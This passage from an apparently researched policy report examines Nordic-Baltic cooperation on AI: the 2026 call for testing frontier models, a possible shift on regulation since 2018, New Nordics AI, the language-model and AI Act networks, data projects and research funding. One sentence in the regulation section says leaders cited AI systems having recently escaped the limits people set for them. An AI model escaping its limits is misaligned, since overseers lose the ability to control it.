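Three days after the Copenhagen meeting, Finland joined a separate initiative in France, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Paris Call fills some of the gaps in the Norwegian-Finnish initiative because it involves companies and France, which had not signed the September call. Norway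 will therefore have to decide how much a regional effort can add to the international ones.

### Did the region change its mind about regulation?

In 2018 the digital ministers agreed to avoid "unnecessary regulation" of AI. In 2026 leaders from six of the same countries asked for mandatory testing before companies deploy their most advanced models. This may reflect a change in position, or the two texts may be about different things.

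Micaelsen, a digital minister, calls for stronger regulation, saying there is no other solution. This sounds very different from the ministers of 2018 and is the best evidence for a change of mind. Attitudes towards technology companies have also hardened more generally. Lahti (2026), in *Nordic countries unite to protect children from tech giants*, reported in October that the Nordic countries had agreed on a manifesto to protect children online and to coordinate tougher rules for the largest companies. However, the manifesto contains little about how governments want to regulate AI.

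One reason to think the 2018 clause on regulation and the September call concern different subjects is their scope. In 2018 the ministers defined AI so broadly that the clause covered both a local council's chatbot and the most advanced research system. The September call covers only frontier models. Most Nordic and Baltic companies use AI but do not build frontier models, so they would bear little of the direct cost of testing them.

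Governments have also continued to ask for lighter rules elsewhere. In June 2026 the digital ministers of D9+, a group of digitally advanced EU countries, adopted the *Luxembourg Declaration* (D9+, 2026), in which they supported simpler European rules and warned against new barriers in the single market. The next day, the Nordic and Baltic prime ministers promised to reduce fragmentation and help companies grow across the region. These positions are compatible with wanting strict tests for a handful of models.

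No minister is known to have explained the 2026 call by referring to the 2018 clause, so the two can only be compared through their texts and what ministers said about each separately. The texts do not contradict each other, because a government can oppose unnecessary regulation and still require testing that it considers necessary. They also cover different subjects, which explains most of the apparent reversal. But the leaders' view of the risks did change. The reason they gave was that AI systems had recently escaped the limits people set for them, a danger the 2018 ministers had not mentioned.

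The call does not represent the view of the whole region. Sweden, which led the work on the 2018 declaration, and Lithuania are both absent from the 2026 list. Staying out would fit the wariness of new AI legislation in Sweden's current strategy, but neither government has given a known public reason for its absence.

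## What has been paid for and built: language models, data and the AI Act

Most of the money for joint Nordic-Baltic work on AI comes from outside MR-DIGITAL. The ministers for cooperation fund a regional AI centre, the culture ministers fund a network on language models, and NordForsk funds research. The digital ministers pay mainly for work on data rules and cross-border public services, much of which has little to do with AI. In the table, a dash means there is no confirmed public figure.

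| Project | Who is behind it | Nordic money | Known results by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Nordics AI | Ministers for cooperation | DKK 30 million over three years | Partners in eight countries; a map of start-ups and funding |
| Language-model network | Ministers for culture | — | No known model or dataset |
| NoBaReg | MR-DIGITAL | About DKK 1 million for activities to October 2026 | Regular meetings; first version of a guide to EU law |
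| Cross-border digital services | MR-DIGITAL | — | A baseline study, a handbook and a technical pilot |
| AI Act network | Nordic Innovation | — | No known public tool |
| Research on responsible AI | NordForsk | Roughly NOK 300 million | 17 projects funded |

### New Nordics AI

The AI centre began as a proposal from 23 experts on ethical AI, whom Nordic Innovation assembled in 2023. They recommended a Nordic centre for responsible AI to help businesses develop and adopt the technology, according to Nordic Innovation's *Nordic-Baltic AI Center becomes a reality*. Nordic Innovation then paid for a pilot project in which AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, worked with AI Finland and the Norwegian trade association IKT Norge. According to Nordic Innovation's *New Nordics AI*, these organisations had to find partners from at least three countries, write a budget and management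 plan, and secure funding for three to five years, with national or private money to match Nordic Innovation's.

Nordic Innovation launched the pilot in Copenhagen on 30 August 2024 at the Nordic-Baltic High-Level Forum on AI Readiness, which drew more than 100 people from governments, companies, universities and foundations. The organisers then published 21 proposals in the forum's *AI Vision for the Nordic region* (2024). They alone took responsibility for the text, so it does not commit the ministers who attended. Their first proposal was the centre, now called a centre for "applied" AI. They also proposed repeating the forum and creating a hub that would publish a yearly report on AI skills. The forum met again in November 2026, but there is no known record of the skills hub opening.

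By this time the emphasis had shifted from using AI responsibly to using it more. Responsible AI is still on the centre's agenda. Gísli Ragnar Guðmundsson, one of the centre's two interim leaders in 2026, conceded in GRIP's *Turning Nordic-Baltic AI collaboration into action* that explanations of the idea had so far been "quite vague", and hoped to present a clearer one towards the end of the year.

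In January 2025 the Nordic Council of Ministers announced that it intended to give the Nordic AI centre DKK 15 million, spread evenly over 2025 to 2027. By June this had doubled to a grant of DKK 30 million over three years, according to AI Sweden's *The Nordic Council of Ministers grants Nordic AI center 30 million DKK* (2025). There is no known public explanation for the increase. Karen Ellemann, the secretary general, still called the grant "not a huge amount, to be honest" in Computer Weekly's *Big tech backers put Nordic AI bid into perspective*, and added that governments had been hard to persuade because the centre's tasks were unclear.

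Ellemann's description is fair. The grant is DKK 10 million a year, or about DKK 0.30 (4 euro cents) for each of the region's roughly 33 million people. The yearly amount is roughly half of MR-DIGITAL's own budget and far too little to train a leading model. Iida Lähdemäki, the other interim leader, told Computer Weekly that the centre was "not trying to build a competitor for OpenAI" and wanted to bring companies and public bodies together on specific industrial problems.

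The centre opened in Helsinki on 22 October 2025, and its main secretariat is in Stockholm. Its five founders are AI Sweden, AI Finland, Digital Dogme from Denmark, TEK Norge (previously IKT Norge) and Almannarómur, Iceland's centre for language technology. New Nordics AI's *Nordic-Baltic AI Center to catalyze rapid uptake of AI across the region* (2025) also lists Google, Microsoft and Nordic Innovation as funders.

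Google and Microsoft's involvement is awkward because the centre also helps to develop policy proposals and wants to strengthen the region's voice in the EU. Google's head for northern Europe, Christine Sørensen, hoped to use the centre's political connections to reform AI regulation, according to Computer Weekly. Lähdemäki insisted that no funder would influence the centre's strategy or work. But the centre agreed with Google, Microsoft and even Nordic Innovation, a public body, not to disclose how much they give, so outsiders cannot check its claim that the companies' donations are smaller than the governments' grant. Publishing the amounts would make Lähdemäki's assurance easier to believe.

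The centre has mostly mapped what already exists. By the time of the GRIP interview, its staff had mapped the region's AI start-ups and the funding available to them, and wanted to map the whole AI sector in each country next. AI Sweden was collecting examples of AI use in healthcare. The leaders also planned to build an "AI Support Hub" for companies and public authorities during 2026, but there is no known record of its opening.

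Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were slow to join New Nordics AI. Computer Weekly described them as "unmoved" when the centre launched, but it admitted partners from all three at the second Copenhagen forum on 6 November 2026, according to *Latvia joins Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation network* (Šimonytė, 2026). Latvia's partner, the national AI centre, had signed a three-year memorandum with New Nordics AI in October. The two will work on the AI Act, technology for regional languages, AI adoption in business and digital skills.

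The forum also produced fourteen non-binding recommendations, including making it easier for AI companies to operate across borders, using validated AI more widely in healthcare, teaching AI in teacher education and coordinating the approach to EU rules on data centres. The 21 proposals of 2024 already covered education and data centres. The digital ministers' statement on digital sovereignty, adopted the same day as the forum, mentions the centre as an existing joint project.

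### Language models

A language model learns from text, so it has less to learn from in a language with few speakers. Its training data contain fewer examples of the language's grammar and idioms, and less about the laws, places and customs that its speakers write about. A model may therefore produce correct Danish that reflects American assumptions. NordForsk's *Culture-Sensitive Assessment and Adjustment of Large Language Models* describes the most successful models as English-dominated and "monocultural". Developers also often test their models in large languages, as Šimonytė points out, and can therefore miss errors in smaller ones.

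The Nordic culture ministers were also worried that companies reveal little about their training data, which makes it hard for a government to check how well the data cover its language. On 29 October 2025 the ministers agreed to fund a Nordic network on language models and gave New Nordics AI, which was a week old, the job of setting it up. The network brings together the national organisations that develop these models so that they can exchange knowledge, find partners and identify what else they need. The announcement, the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic ministers for culture invest in joint network for AI language models* (2025), does not give the amount of funding.

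The ministers' announcement mentions models only as something the countries might invest in later, so the network shares knowledge and coordinates but does not train models. Computer Weekly reported that ministers had promised the centre money to develop its own large Nordic model, but the announcement is better evidence. No dataset, test or model is known from the network's first year.

Coordination could still save work. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are similar enough that training a model on text in one can improve it in the others, and national teams could agree on common tests. The network's members have not yet published anything of either kind.

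Iceland has had more visible results from working with a large developer. Guðmundsson, who works for Almannarómur, told GRIP that the organisation's efforts had made Icelandic the second language in ChatGPT after English. This is a participant's own account. The approach makes sense for a small country because the developer already has the computing power, but it leaves Iceland dependent on a foreign company to keep supporting its language. The digital ministers now want less of that kind of dependence.

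The clearest regional plan for new datasets is a NordForsk research project. Language institutions and research groups will compile matching open datasets in Danish, Swedish, Faroese, Latvian and both written forms of Norwegian, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Culture-Sensitive Assessment and Adjustment of Large Language Models*. Researchers can then compare how well one model handles each language. The plan does not include Finnish, Icelandic, Estonian, Lithuanian or Greenlandic.

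### Data sharing

In 2018 the ministers promised better access to data so that AI could improve services. MR-DIGITAL has since supported two main projects on data, but neither is mainly about AI.

NoBaReg officials concentrate on EU data laws. These include the Data Act, which covers access to data from connected devices and switching between cloud providers, and the Data Governance Act, which covers the reuse of protected public data. The group meets mainly in person. Its minutes omit some of the discussion so that officials can speak freely, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government.

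At the group's first meeting, in November 2022, the officials gave priority to the Data Governance Act because the EU had not yet adopted the AI Act. In March 2024 they compared which national authorities might enforce the AI Act. Some doubted that data protection agencies, which are used to approving or rejecting things, would encourage innovation. By April 2025 AI was no longer part of the group's mandate, according to NoBaReg's *Annotated agenda* (2025). When Estonia asked about working together on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI products under an authority's supervision, the coordinators offered a follow-up meeting and said they might look for support elsewhere.

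At a meeting in Gdańsk in June 2025, the group chose two of the six possible joint products that the coordinators had outlined, according to NoBaReg's *Annotated agenda* (2025) for that month. One was an interactive map of the boards that oversee EU digital rules, with their members, powers and overlaps. The other was an online guide to where laws such as the AI Act and the Data Act overlap or conflict, with practical scenarios for authorities and companies. The group planned to put the work out to tender. In Riga in February 2026, the coordinators presented the first results of an "EU Law Explorer", which appears to be one of these products. Latvia also prepared to take over the coordination from 1 November.

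The officials agreed on tools, but their governments still differed in how they carried out EU data law. In April 2025, five months before the Data Act was due to apply, the officials compared progress on choosing an authority to enforce it. Finland expected to send a bill to parliament within weeks, Latvia had eight authorities in discussions, and Norway had not started. The group had acknowledged in March 2024 that alignment is difficult without a formal mandate. Later in 2024, Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, told the officials that the region might need another five to ten years to interpret the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in the same way. Motzfeldt thought structured cooperation could shorten that, given political will.

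The online guide may also need an early rewrite. In April 2025 the officials wanted products that would not go out of date quickly. In November, five months after they chose the guide, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would move much of the Data Governance Act and nearly all of the Open Data Directive into the Data Act. The guide covers both of those laws.

MR-DIGITAL's other data project is the programme for cross-border digital services, which dates from 2020. It covers electronic IDs that work abroad, data exchange between public authorities, and digital services between countries. The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir) lists a 2021 baseline study and a 2023 handbook on cross-border data exchange among its publications.

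The programme also included a pilot of the EU's "once-only" system. EU law requires countries to make 21 procedures fully digital. The system lets an authority in one country obtain a document from an authority in another, so the applicant does not have to find and submit it. Legal and technical experts tested whether the design suited the region's systems. The pilot ended in June 2023, according to Digdir, and a successor project followed in 2024.

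The once-only system could help someone who moves from Vilnius to Oslo, but it contributes little to AI because it transfers one person's certificate when that person needs it. AI developers need large collections of data and permission to reuse them, which is closer to what the ministers promised in 2018.

### The AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk and leaves many of the technical details to European standards. Each country appoints its own authorities to enforce the Act. A small company therefore has to work out whether its product counts as high-risk, which standards apply and whom to ask.

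New Nordics AI leads a network that is meant to make complying with the AI Act easier. Nordic Innovation's *Establishing a Nordic AI Act Implementation Network* describes a platform that will bring together existing compliance tools and good national practice, especially for start-ups and small companies without their own lawyers. Nordic Innovation funds the project for 2025 and 2026. Lähdemäki told GRIP that most companies wanted to know what the Act means in practice, and Guðmundsson saw a shortage of people who can audit how companies use AI.

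The network can explain the Act but has no power to decide what it means, so a regulator could still disagree with a company that follows the network's advice. A sandbox gives companies more protection. A European Commission official told NoBaReg in 2024 that authorities would not fine companies that followed a sandbox's guidance, although customers or others could still sue them. In 2026, New Nordics AI was involved in a preliminary study on a joint Nordic sandbox. The Nordic Council of Ministers supports a separate project that maps how the countries set up their own sandboxes, according to GRIP's *New Nordics AI brings innovation to the Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation*. There is no known joint sandbox yet.

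The AI Act applies in Norway and Iceland only after the EU and the EEA countries outside it add the Act to the EEA Agreement, and Norway and Iceland then put it into national law. Norway's government wanted to do this quickly, according to Computer Weekly, but it is unconfirmed whether either country has completed both steps. The first step can take more than a year. The Data Act entered into force in the EU in January 2024 and was still not part of the EEA Agreement in April 2025. Norwegian and Icelandic companies that sell AI systems in the EU have to follow the AI Act there in any case, so the network can be useful to them before the Act becomes law at home.

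The Act has also changed since the network began. In a separate part of the Digital Omnibus on the AI Act, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. After the EU amended the Act in 2026, the centre's leaders told GRIP that their task remained the same, and Lähdemäki thought companies might need even more support while the rules were uncertain.

Later deadlines give the network more time to build its tools, but they also give companies less reason to ask for help now. A bigger problem is that the project is due to end in 2026, so the network may run out of money for this work before companies have to meet the postponed requirements.

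### Research grants and evaluations

Research receives by far the largest sum. NordForsk is putting roughly NOK 300 million into 17 projects on responsible AI, or about NOK 18 million each on average. MR-DIGITAL does not award these grants. One NordForsk project received SEK 19.9 million over three years to map AI in public services across the Nordic region and study its effects on society, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Creating a monitoring hub to map use of AI in the Nordics*. That grant is a little under half the size of New Nordics AI's total grant. The project could also give governments a baseline they now lack for measuring changes in how much AI public services use.

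No known assessment measures whether the region's joint AI and data projects have improved services, raised AI use or made compliance cheaper. There is no known independent evaluation or audit of New Nordics AI, its two networks or NoBaReg, and there are no known figures on how many people or companies use their work. NoBaReg's officials noted in 2024 that people inside and outside the group saw it as successful and valuable, but the minutes contain no evidence to support that view.

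NordForsk has published a report on the main findings of an earlier round of digitalisation research projects, in which the researchers said that working across borders had improved the quality of their work. They may well be right, but they depend on such grants and so have a reason to answer favourably. Their answers also don't show whether they would have done equally good work with national money.

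Basic usage figures need not be hard to collect. At NoBaReg's meeting in Riga, Latvian officials reported that their national data-exchange platform had 71 data providers, 278 datasets and 46 data users. New Nordics AI could publish similar figures for the companies that use its AI Act tools. An evaluator would also have to compare those companies with similar non-users to find out whether the tools reduce the cost of compliance.
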